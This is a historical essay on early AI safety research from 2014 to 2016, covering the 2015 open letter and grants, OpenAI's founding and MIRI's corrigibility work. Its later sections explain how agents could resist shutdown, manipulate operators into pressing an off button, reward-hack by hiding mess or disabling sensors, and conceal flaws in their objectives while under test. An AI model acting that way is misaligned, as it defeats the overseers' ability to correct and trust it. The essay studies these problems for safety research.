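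Yudkowsky had a stronger case about what Open Philanthropy promoted in public. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would learn that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If that memory is accurate, Open Philanthropy's public position was more relaxed than the views of some insiders. Even so, its published estimates were bold for their time. Cotra's report predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, whereas a group of superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2030 would cost $100 million.

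It is also too early to say whose dates were better. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and suggested in December 2022 that a child conceived then might not live to see kindergarten. Read as medians, these give a date between 2028 and 2030. The commenter estimated that Yudkowsky's date will prove closer than Cotra's if AI able to replace humanity arrives before about 2037. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, saying that his answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew.

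## 2015: AI safety gains signatories, money and institutions

At the start of 2015, the two main institutes working on AI safety had a little over $2 million a year between them. By the end of the year, thousands of people, including Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for such research. Thirty-seven teams had won grants, and donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, a new laboratory whose founders were worried about how people might build and use AI. But few of the grants concerned deep learning, and OpenAI mainly worked on developing AI itself.

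### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston, held a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped to organise it and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, according to CRASSH, another research centre at the university. Conn (2015), writing in the institute's review of the year, counted about 80 guests, including AI researchers, business leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, also attended.

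Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. She was writing for the organisers, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI's dangers are not typical of their field. The names on the published letter are better evidence of a change. The letter appeared on 11 January with over 70 signatures, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the three founders of DeepMind were among the first to sign. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the panel that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion six years earlier, also signed.

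The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They called this research important and timely, and agreed that it could start at once. They did not promise to do or fund any of it, or to slow down their other work. The letter refers only to "potential pitfalls" and never mentions superintelligence or extinction, so researchers could sign it even if they thought Bostrom's argument was nonsense. This helps explain why both Yudkowsky and LeCun signed it, as did more than 8,000 other people later.

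### Verification, validity, security and control

The letter came with a longer list of research topics, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as the article *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the list had nothing to do with superintelligence. One topic was who should be liable for accidents involving self-driving cars. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. The list grouped its computer science topics under four headings.

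Verification means proving that a system meets a formal requirement. Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking its code mathematically against a specification. For an AI system, the proof would have the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ

For a self-driving car, φ might be that pedestrians never move faster than 10 metres a second, and ψ that the car never hits one. Learning makes such proofs harder, because nobody writes down the rules the system ends up following. Statistical theory offers some guarantees for learned systems, but they mostly assume that new cases resemble the training data, and they need very large samples. To be 95% confident that a finished system fails in fewer than one case in a million, a tester needs about three million random cases without a failure.

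Validity concerns whether the requirement was the right one. The example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again. With 10 grams of dirt on the floor, cleaning once earns a score of 10, while five rounds of dumping and cleaning earn 50 and leave the floor no cleaner. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor. Verification cannot catch this mistake, since the robot meets its specification. A proof can also fail in practice because φ is false, for example if a cyclist crosses the road at 12 metres a second.

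Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Russell and colleagues discussed software flaws such as Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 that let attackers read web servers' memory. For more capable systems, they proposed research on "containers", which would restrict what a system could do if its designers had failed to make it behave well.

Research on control is about whether people can still step in once a system is running. A near-term example is a self-driving car returning control to its driver. In the long term, a capable agent might resist being switched off, for the reasons Bostrom had given. Researchers call a system corrigible if it doesn't resist such correction, and some had begun to look for mathematical designs with this property.

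The document mentions neural networks only once, in a clause about attempts to verify them. Its discussion of security doesn't mention adversarial examples, although Goodfellow and colleagues had published their quick method of producing them a few weeks before the conference. Russell and colleagues listed speech recognition and image classification among AI's recent successes, but credited them to shared theory, data and processing power. The passage most relevant to deep learning is about how a system's learned version of a human concept would carry over to radically new situations, a problem on which they noted that little work existed.

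They also argued that the research was worth paying for even if human-level AI was unlikely, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. As a warning against confidently dismissing the possibility, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because an insurer has to pay after a fire, while nobody could guarantee that research done in 2015 would be useful when powerful AI arrived.

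### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. He explained that he had seen leading AI researchers say safety was important, and that he agreed with them. This was a generous reading of the letter. The donation was far more money than the field was used to. The institute received about 300 proposals for grants totalling nearly $100 million.

The first round had only $6 million of Musk's money, and he required the institute to spend it evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy reviewed the proposals with help from its adviser Dario Amodei, concluded that good ones would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. On 1 July the institute announced grants of about $7 million to 37 teams (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*), though it now gives the total as $6.5 million. Spread over three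 years, the grants roughly doubled what the two older institutes had been raising.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes the projects. Some fit under more than one heading, but by main subject they divide roughly as follows:

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security of machine learning | 5 | Classifiers that notice when an input is unlike anything in their training data |
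| Human preferences and ethics | 8 | Working out what people want from their choices, even though they procrastinate |
| Verification, explanation and the design of agents | 9 | Proofs about agents that rewrite their own programs |
| Economics, law, weapons and policy | 8 | Liability for harm caused by autonomous systems |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | When computers will match the processing power of a brain |
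| Training and meetings | 3 | A summer programme for gifted school students |

About a third of the 37 projects dealt with machine learning, counting those that used it for some other purpose, such as inferring preferences. Only two were about deep learning. One aimed to predict when an image network was about to be wrong, so that a robot relying on it could avoid a dangerous movement. The other asked whether deep networks could learn moral concepts the way people do. The largest award was £1 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. It went to Oxford to expand its work on AI's long-term effects, including a policy centre run jointly with Cambridge.

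Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" and suspected that the size of the grants was the reason. Reviewers favoured requests under $100,000, applicants had to write long proposals, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than one graduate student would normally cost. Google and Facebook were recruiting deep learning researchers at the time, so grants of this size can't have been very attractive. The institute had also sent applicants a list of priorities that barely mentioned neural networks.

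In 2017, Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme and reported that grant holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's AI grants, considered four of the projects especially likely to help the field grow and nine others promising. He had low confidence in these judgements, and he was not a neutral judge because he had helped run the programme and write its list of priorities. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it, which nobody could detect by counting papers and workshops.

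Later in July 2015, the institute published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun and Hassabis. Unlike signing the January letter, signing this one meant taking a side on a specific government policy.

### Open Philanthropy's case for acting early

Open Philanthropy had wondered for some time why mainstream computer scientists took so little interest in the arguments about AI risk. It paused its investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which it then attended. In August, in an overview GiveWell published, it concluded that the stakes were extremely high, few people were working on the problem, and useful research seemed possible. It had also asked senior computer scientists for arguments against preparing for AI risk, and found none convincing.

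GiveWell could not tell whether the signatories of the January letter had meant to support research on losing control of AI. If they had, GiveWell saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they hadn't, they had signed without much thought, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the danger were failing to do so. GiveWell counted that as a reason for concern too. Since GiveWell would have been concerned whatever the signatories believed, their signatures cannot count in this argument as evidence that the danger is real. The argument better supports the claim that the question was neglected.

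The overview's main doubt was about timing. GiveWell thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. By then many more researchers might be working on them, with the actual systems in front of them, and their work could make everything done in 2015 redundant. It gave several reasons to start anyway:

- Some risks might arrive sooner, judging by the early dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey.
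- A mature research field takes years to build, and it might need to exist well before the technology does.
- Early work could shape the field for decades.
- Much of the research would also help with nearer problems, such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The survey is weak support, for the reasons given in the previous section. The time needed to build a field is a stronger reason, because a student who began a doctorate in 2015 would not finish until about 2020 and would take longer still to train others. Building a field is also a reason to spend money on people, because they can learn new techniques if those designed for the systems of 2015 are useless by 2035.

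GiveWell also worried that drawing attention to AI could lead to premature regulation. It expected technical research to make this less likely, since governments would feel less need to intervene if computer scientists were visibly dealing with the risks. It added that the use of AI for war or social control might matter as much as losing control of it, and that the existing institutes had mostly neglected these uses. Amodei suggested that one of the least studied dangers was that a country might expect a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, which could upset nuclear deterrence.

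### OpenAI and the case for openness

On 11 December, during the NIPS conference, Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with themselves as co-chairs and Ilya Sutskever as research director. They and other donors pledged $1 billion, the year's largest promise of money and more than 140 times the total of the July grants. The laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The pledge was for developing AI in a way that would benefit everyone, which included safety research but was not limited to it.

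The founders said they would encourage their researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. They reasoned that AI is most dangerous when one company or government has far more of it than anyone else, and that if many people have it, they can keep each other in check.

Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* that sharing AI addresses the wrong danger. Sharing helps if AI is easy to control and the main risk is that a selfish owner will keep it. If AI is hard to control, sharing also gives it to the least careful developer. If ten groups have the same system and each independently has a 5% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Openness can still be the better policy if the other groups can contain the damage. That depends on how quickly a system could become too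 powerful to stop, which both sides could only guess at in 2015.

OpenAI eventually received little more than $130 million in donations, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to attract investors. That year it also initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it has since kept the weights of its most capable models private.

### Distant risks and present harms

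The new attention to superintelligence annoyed many AI researchers. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that it was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Seth Baum quoted her in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and listed some of the problems that existing and near-future AI posed, including decisions biased by race or gender, excessive violence by military robots, and injuries from machines in hospitals, factories and cars.

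Baum (2016) replied that nobody had to choose, because some measures would help with both kinds of risk. A military drone should kill its target without killing civilians, and a superintelligence built to trade shares should not attack people. Both machines should pursue their goals without harmful side effects, and nobody yet knew how to ensure this in general. Baum also wanted AI researchers to care less about technology for its own sake, and governments to hire people who understood it, though high salaries in industry made such hiring difficult. He had an interest in the dispute, since his institute had received one of the Musk-funded grants to study superintelligence.

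His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a shared problem doesn't guarantee a shared solution, and each grant can pay for only one project. The 2015 programme gives some support to each side. It funded work on weapons, liability and financial markets, so concern about the distant future had brought money to nearer problems too. But Crawford had a point about bias, since the list of priorities mentioned race and gender only once, in a remark about who might lose income to automation, and none of the 37 projects had biased algorithms as its main subject.

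### Deep learning, Bostrom and the famous endorsers

Baum credited this attention to Bostrom and to celebrities such as Musk and Bill Gates. The Oxford Martin School likewise traced the growth of Bostrom's institute to *Superintelligence*, which both Musk and Gates had endorsed. The timing supports Baum. The book came out in the summer of 2014, and the Puerto Rico conference took place six months later, before DeepMind's Atari paper appeared in *Nature* and before the 152-layer image network and AlphaGo. The results of 2015 therefore cannot have started the movement, though those of 2012 to 2014 may have helped.

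The best reason to think they did is that the main arguments were not new and had failed to impress the 2009 panel. Selman attributed the change of mood since then to progress in machine perception. He later won one of the July grants, to study how quickly AI might go beyond human level. According to the project's summary, there was a general consensus that AI would reach human level on a range of tasks within one or two decades, a more confident forecast than those in surveys of the time.

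Deep learning probably made AI researchers more willing to listen, while the book gave them an argument to consider and Musk supplied the money. These causes can't be completely separated, because the book appeared just as the results were accumulating. But if deep learning had been the main cause, its problems would surely have featured more prominently in the research that followed. One Oxford team, which won a grant to work out which kinds of safety research deserved funding, wrote in its summary that it did not expect superintelligent systems to have the same architectures as the AI of 2015.

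## 2014 to 2016: safety research turns from idealised agents to learned systems

In 2014 and 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the mathematics of idealised agents and mostly left deep learning aside. It aimed to prepare for a superintelligence of unknown design by studying problems that any design would face. In the same years, a few machine-learning researchers argued for studying the ways trained systems already went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems based on that argument, and the same year MIRI added an agenda on machine learning to its older one.

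### Problems that more computing power would not solve

MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to do if the task were far simpler. *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter that controls some robotic factories and has one goal, to make as much diamond as possible. This goal is much easier to define than human welfare, because diamond is carbon in which every atom is bonded to four others, but nobody knew how to write a program that would pursue it.

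Some tasks are easier in principle, such as answering questions about pictures shown by an imaginary indestructible box that scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a program could treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that contradict its observations, give more weight to the simpler ones, and choose the answers they predict will score best. It uses only the predicted scores, so the inner workings of each hypothesis don't matter. The box must be indestructible because otherwise the plan with the highest score would probably be to break it open and alter it.

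The real world provides no score for the amount of diamond in it, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check their bonds. It would also have to keep track of them as the model changed. If it discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in the new model would be labelled "carbon", and the program would have to work out what its goal now referred to.

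Soares therefore separated problems that people could solve with enough computing power from those they couldn't. He called deep learning a powerful tool for problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force, which explains why deep learning's successes had so little effect on MIRI's agenda. MIRI, which had three researchers, chose problems from the second group that could be studied mathematically right away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

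He also argued that testing a superintelligent system would not be enough. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves. He thought theory could help, as it had with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a program could play it perfectly in principle, and a practical program beat the world champion 46 years later.

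In the comments, Jacob Cannell objected that machine learning is a field of approximations, like computer graphics, where people judge techniques by experiment because the systems are too complicated to analyse. He suggested testing safety long before superintelligence, for instance on a population of 100 childlike AIs, and carrying forward the safest designs. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems could have said the same about their ad hoc rules, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a theory of probabilistic reasoning that replaced many of those rules. Cannell answered that this theory had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere. The history supports Cannell on that point, but a method that makes systems capable doesn't necessarily give anyone grounds to trust them.

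Another commenter thought that assuming unlimited computing power could lead researchers to study the wrong question. A real system would use many rough models and switch between them, so it would never have to transfer its goal to a single true model of the world. It would still need to connect "carbon" across its models, but any useful general AI would need that ability, and ordinary researchers would probably develop it. If so, the diamond problem fails MIRI's own test that others be unlikely to solve it.

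### An agent that accepts correction

Another of MIRI's research problems was how to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that rational agents have a default incentive to resist being shut down or having their preferences changed. This incentive follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't require the agent to fear death.

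Take a robot that has to fill a cauldron, a task that also introduces the problem in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. With invented numbers, a full cauldron is worth 100 points to the robot, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will press the off button first. Disabling the button costs the robot 1 point of effort, and so does getting the operators to press it. The table shows its expected score for three values that a designer might give to being shut down:

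| Value of being shut down | Leaves the button alone | Disables the button | Gets people to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 99 | −1 |
| 120 | 106 | 99 | 119 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

If a shutdown is worth nothing to the robot, its best option is to disable the button. If a shutdown is worth more than a full cauldron, its best option is to get itself shut down, for instance by frightening its operators. It leaves the button alone only when the two outcomes are worth about the same.

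A fixed value can't keep them equal. If the well turns out to be nearly dry and the robot now has only a 50% chance of filling the cauldron, carrying on is worth 50, and a shutdown worth 100 becomes attractive again. A proposal called utility indifference therefore adds an offset, θ, when someone presses the button. In the version given in *Utility indifference*,

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

U_X is the robot's normal goal, and U_Y is the goal of shutting down properly. Each maximum is the expected value of the best action available. If carrying on is worth 50 points and the best possible shutdown is worth 10, the offset is 40, so the robot expects 50 points whether it carries on or shuts down.

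Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a good off switch. The agent must not want to prevent people from pressing the switch or cause them to press it, and it must want to keep the switch working even if it can rewrite its own program. Indifference can meet the first two requirements but gives the agent no reason to meet the third. If the switch's wiring comes loose and repairing it would lose the agent 1 point, the agent expects 99 points with the repair and 100 without it, so it leaves the switch broken. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein also found a flaw in this version of the offset. A warning sign was that the formula subtracts the value of the shutdown goal, so the offset grows as the prospects for a proper shutdown get worse.

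In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defended the design in the table's middle row, an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would press its own off button if it had access to it, and one that became able to escape human control would shut down instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, which Goldstein considers a less serious problem than they did. That may be right if the AI can always reach the button, but then it would have no reason to do any work.

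The argument for resistance applies to any system that compares the expected results of its actions and picks the best, whatever its design, but real systems may not work that way. In 2014 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore complained that some well-known thought experiments about dangerous AI assumed a particular architecture. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) says he at first rejected the complaint because he knew he had made no such assumption, but decided after long discussions that it contained an important point. A later discussion, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, makes a similar objection about systems trained by reinforcement learning, describing them as a "grab bag of heuristics" that happen to earn high reward, with no separate goal and model of the world. Such a system might never work out that a shutdown would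 lower its score, though it could still learn to avoid shutdowns if avoiding them had earned it reward.

### Engineering problems that already existed

People who worked on machine learning had doubted MIRI's strategy for some time. At an October 2013 meeting, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often agreed that MIRI's strategy was bad. He added that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

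In June 2015, Steinhardt (2015), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, set out an alternative for other AI researchers. He asked whether AI deserved as much care as engineers give to a bridge, and whether it also needed precautions beyond that. His answer to the first question was a firm yes, because machine learning did not yet meet even ordinary engineering standards. He named four faults in trained models:

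- They are opaque. A model may have hundreds of thousands of weights, so people find it hard to see how it makes a prediction.
- They are monolithic. Engineers cannot divide them into parts and change one part without affecting the rest.
- They are fragile. One program for picking out names in text had an accuracy of 92% on one collection and 58% on another that looked similar.
- They are poorly understood. Researchers had few useful ways to predict whether a model trained in one situation would work in another.

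He tentatively answered yes to the second question. He listed several ways AI could harm a large part of humanity, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and a capable system that pursues too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely but plausible, and that the total risk might still be large. A bridge has to do only a few things, such as not fall down, and engineers can measure the properties that make it safe. People would want an AI to do far more, and nobody knew which few properties would make it safe.

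Steinhardt thought useful research could start immediately. He wanted systems to learn human values, since designers wrote the goals of nearly all existing systems by hand. But he warned that people are often wrong about their own values and don't always live up to them, so a system that imitated their choices would learn their faults too. He also wanted better ways to state what a system should do. Even for a nearly perfect speech transcriber, it was unclear what formal language could express the requirement that it transcribe speech correctly. His other proposals were to make AI reasoning transparent and to study particular risks in more detail.

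In August, GiveWell published a similar list of research areas from Amodei and Steinhardt:

1. Systems that learn values and goals, so that nobody has to program them by hand.
2. Better calibration, meaning that a system can tell its reliable predictions from those that might be badly wrong.
3. Decisions that people can understand more easily.
4. Performance that holds up when the context changes.
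5. Better user interfaces.

If a well-calibrated system makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence, about 900 should be correct. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled with altered digits was confident in its wrong answers, so it was badly calibrated on them. In the spring of 2015, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah told Open Philanthropy that most work on training methods aimed at accuracy, with much less on calibration, transparency and fairness. One reason, they said, was that accuracy can be measured by checking predictions one at a time, whereas calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions.

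### Would today's failures resemble tomorrow's?

Using this research to prepare for advanced AI depended on three premises. One was that advanced AI might be built with methods like those of 2015. In a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor of MIRI called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with existing machine-learning systems. Even a 30% chance of this would justify having some people prepare for it.

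One objection was that another method might replace deep learning. Amodei and colleagues replied that similar problems were likely to arise in other kinds of AI. Their argument is convincing for problems that come from learning itself, because any system that learns from examples can meet a case unlike those examples, whether it uses a neural network or the drawing programs of Bayesian program learning. It is less convincing for research on the details of a particular network. The premise that deep learning would remain important held up well over the next decade, since the language models that followed were also neural networks trained by gradient descent.

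Another premise was that researchers could already study the relevant failures. For example, anyone could try to improve the program whose accuracy fell from 92% to 58% in new conditions. Steinhardt added that such research would often make existing systems more useful, so it would have some value even if advanced AI never came.

The most disputed premise was that a solution found on weak systems would still work on strong ones. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, stressed in 2015 that safety methods had to scale with intelligence. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, summarised his point that otherwise a large gap would open between what people could do safely with machine learning and what they could do efficiently. Developers would then have to give up performance to stay safe, and those who did would fall behind their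 competitors.

Christiano also looked for designs that could tolerate some errors in what a system had learned, and he proposed an "advisor game" as a possible way to define transparency. He later ran OpenAI's team working on language model alignment (Filan, 2021), so he carried his concern with scaling into practical research.

Small failures may not resemble large ones. Suppose a robot has learned a score for each of a million possible plans, and every score is right except that of one harmful plan, which it wrongly rates highest. The average error is tiny. A weak system that considers 100 plans at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the harmful one, and a test of 1,000 random plans would miss it 99.9% of the time. A more capable system that used the same scores but considered every plan would choose the harmful one every time.

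The reply is that researchers can study this effect too, by giving a system more search and watching how its choices change. That works only while the system is weak enough for people to recognise a bad choice. The dispute continued after deep learning had advanced much further. In a discussion of *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, one side wanted detailed reasoning about how safety methods would scale, and the other expected more from trying to align models that already outdid people at narrow tasks. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* calls that work a "microcosm" of the long-term problem, because people already have to train a system whose output they can't easily judge.

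### Legg's priorities and the dispute over interpretability

The two approaches met at the NIPS symposium of December 2015, where one panel discussed research priorities. Krakovna reported that Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended four subjects:

- goal-system stability, or keeping a system's goals from changing in unwanted ways
- interruptibility, so that people can stop a system while it is running
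- sandboxing, or containing a system so that it can't affect the outside world
- turning thought experiments, such as those in *Superintelligence*, into formal problems

Although Legg had co-founded a company known for deep learning, most of his list was closer to MIRI's agenda than to the list from Amodei and Steinhardt. His doctoral work on idealised agents makes this less surprising, and Soares used that work's role in the founding of DeepMind as an example of theory coming before practice. Legg thought AI safety was both overblown and underemphasised, because the press made the dangers seem imminent while the hard research problems got too little attention. Even Andrew Ng, who had dismissed worries about general AI at the same event, said that someone should work on long-term safety, though the work did not appeal to him.

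The speakers disagreed about interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and why it gives a particular output. Yann LeCun thought its main benefit was to make systems more robust. He expected better transfer learning, which helps a system use old knowledge in new conditions, to do the same without making the system less effective. Percy Liang of Stanford, Steinhardt's adviser, replied that people also need to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. LeCun answered that even decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, are not always as transparent as people assume, because a tree with 10,000 questions is hard to follow. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft said the field needed a clearer definition of interpretability before it could draw any conclusions.

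Dwork's point applies to both of the others, since a network's programmers could understand it when a person denied a loan because of its output could not. But LeCun's argument fails under any definition if the danger is a wrong goal, because a system that transfers well to new conditions will pursue a wrong goal reliably in all of them. People might have to look inside the system to discover that its goal is wrong.

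### The five problems of the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues published their list in June 2016. They came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that talk of superintelligence could make discussion of accidents needlessly speculative. Olah wrote in the announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, that it was essential to ground concerns in real machine-learning research.

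This framing suited the audience because researchers who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still work on stopping a robot from breaking things. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers at the White House meetings on AI that summer had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

The paper illustrates each problem with a way that an office-cleaning robot could go wrong. Two of the problems arise because the designer has chosen the wrong objective, so they would remain even with unlimited data and perfect learning.

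**Negative side effects** occur when the objective covers one task and ignores everything else. Suppose a robot gets 20 points for moving a box across a room and loses one point per second. Going straight takes 10 seconds but knocks over a vase, while going around the vase takes 12. The robot therefore scores 10 points on the straight route and 8 on the longer one. A 5-point penalty for breaking the vase would solve this case, but an office contains too many breakable things for anyone to list.

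A general penalty for changing the room would make the list unnecessary. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its original state, but this also gives the robot a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. "Nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how the program describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constant change or as no change.

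Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence, so that it doesn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to spill it. One measure of influence, called empowerment, is the most information that an agent's actions can convey to its future surroundings. A robot that can put a pencil in any of 16 places has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. A robot with a button that can cut the power to a million homes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the penalty would be larger for the robot with the pencil, although it can do far less harm. The penalty might also lead a robot to break a vase now to remove its own option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues offered these ideas as starting points.

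**Reward hacking** means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer didn't want. If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who might point out more. The objective is rightly about mess, but the robot can satisfy it without cleaning. A more capable robot will find more of these tricks, which may explain why researchers had studied the problem so little when their systems were weak.

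**Scalable supervision**, which the paper also calls scalable oversight, is needed when people know what they want but can't check the system's behaviour often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. It can ask people whether something is theirs, but not about every object. If it handles 1,000 objects a week, including ten lost items, and asks about 20 objects chosen at random, it will ask about only one lost item every five weeks on average. A robot that has learned which objects are doubtful might ask about all ten every week with the same number of questions.

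The other two problems can occur even when the objective is correct, because the robot learns from too little experience or the wrong experience. **Safe exploration** means trying new actions without doing serious harm. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. DeepMind's Atari program explored by sometimes acting at random, which could at worst lose it a game. If a robot took 10,000 actions a day, chose 1% of them at random, and had 50 possible actions, one of which was putting the mop in the socket, it would do so about twice a day.

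**Distributional shift** is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Robot behaviour that is safe in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, so the robot should detect that it is somewhere new and act more cautiously. The worst errors are those the system makes without signalling any uncertainty.

Amodei and colleagues expected all five problems to matter more as reinforcement learning improved, systems worked in more complex environments, and people gave them more autonomy. A speech recogniser's mistakes usually harm nobody because a person reads the text, but a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone has time to step in.

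### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

Taylor and colleagues listed eight problems in systems like those of 2016 but much more capable. Their list overlaps with the cleaning robot's:

| *Concrete Problems* | Closest topic in Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Impact measures: objectives that discourage side effects |
| Reward hacking | Environmental goals: objectives about the world itself, not about what the system's sensors report |
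| Scalable supervision | Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that help people judge its work |
| Safe exploration | None |
| Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity: noticing when the training data doesn't settle a case, and asking |
| None | Imitating people reliably at difficult tasks |
| None | Concepts that exclude odd and borderline cases |
| None | Mild optimisation: stopping once a goal is achieved well enough |
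| None | Removing incentives to deceive people or compete for resources |

They illustrated ambiguity with a well-known parable about a US Army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the photographs, the Soviet tanks all appeared on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier seemed very good at identifying insects on microscope slides, but each species' slides were made on a different day, and the classifier was using the size of the air bubbles, which varied by day. A good system would detect that its examples didn't show which feature mattered and would ask for clarification.

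The two agendas differ most in how reliable a solution has to be. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They rejected methods guaranteed to be right only 95% of the time, and any solution that works only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. A robot that leaves its off button working only because it doesn't know where the button is would not meet their standard, though it would pass most tests in 2016.

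This standard is right for a system that could cause a catastrophe with one mistake, but it is so strict that almost no method of the time came close to meeting it, which made partial progress hard to recognise. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, could count a fall in the number of broken vases as an improvement.

MIRI's list also included a problem that the cleaning robot doesn't illustrate. Suppose a system understands that its objective contains a mistake and that its programmers would correct the mistake if they knew. It then has a reason to hide the mistake, because after the correction it would no longer pursue its present objective. The argument about the off button uses the same reasoning. Tests could be misleading, since the system would behave well while people were checking. No system in 2016 had the understanding this requires, so nobody could study the problem directly.

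Taylor and colleagues valued both the older agenda on idealised agents and *Concrete Problems*, and said that conversations with Christiano had inspired some of their topics. They described *Concrete Problems* as more concrete than their own list, which focused on broader, less explored questions. The groups had come to mostly agree on what could go wrong, but they still disagreed about what evidence would show that a solution worked.

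### What the list of 2016 gained and left out

The change made safety research much easier to join. A doctoral student could build a simulated room with a vase in it, train an agent and measure whether a new penalty helped keep it from breaking the vase, without holding any view about superintelligence. Other researchers could repeat the experiment. MIRI's work on corrigibility had produced clear requirements but no system to test solutions on, and few people had the training to contribute.

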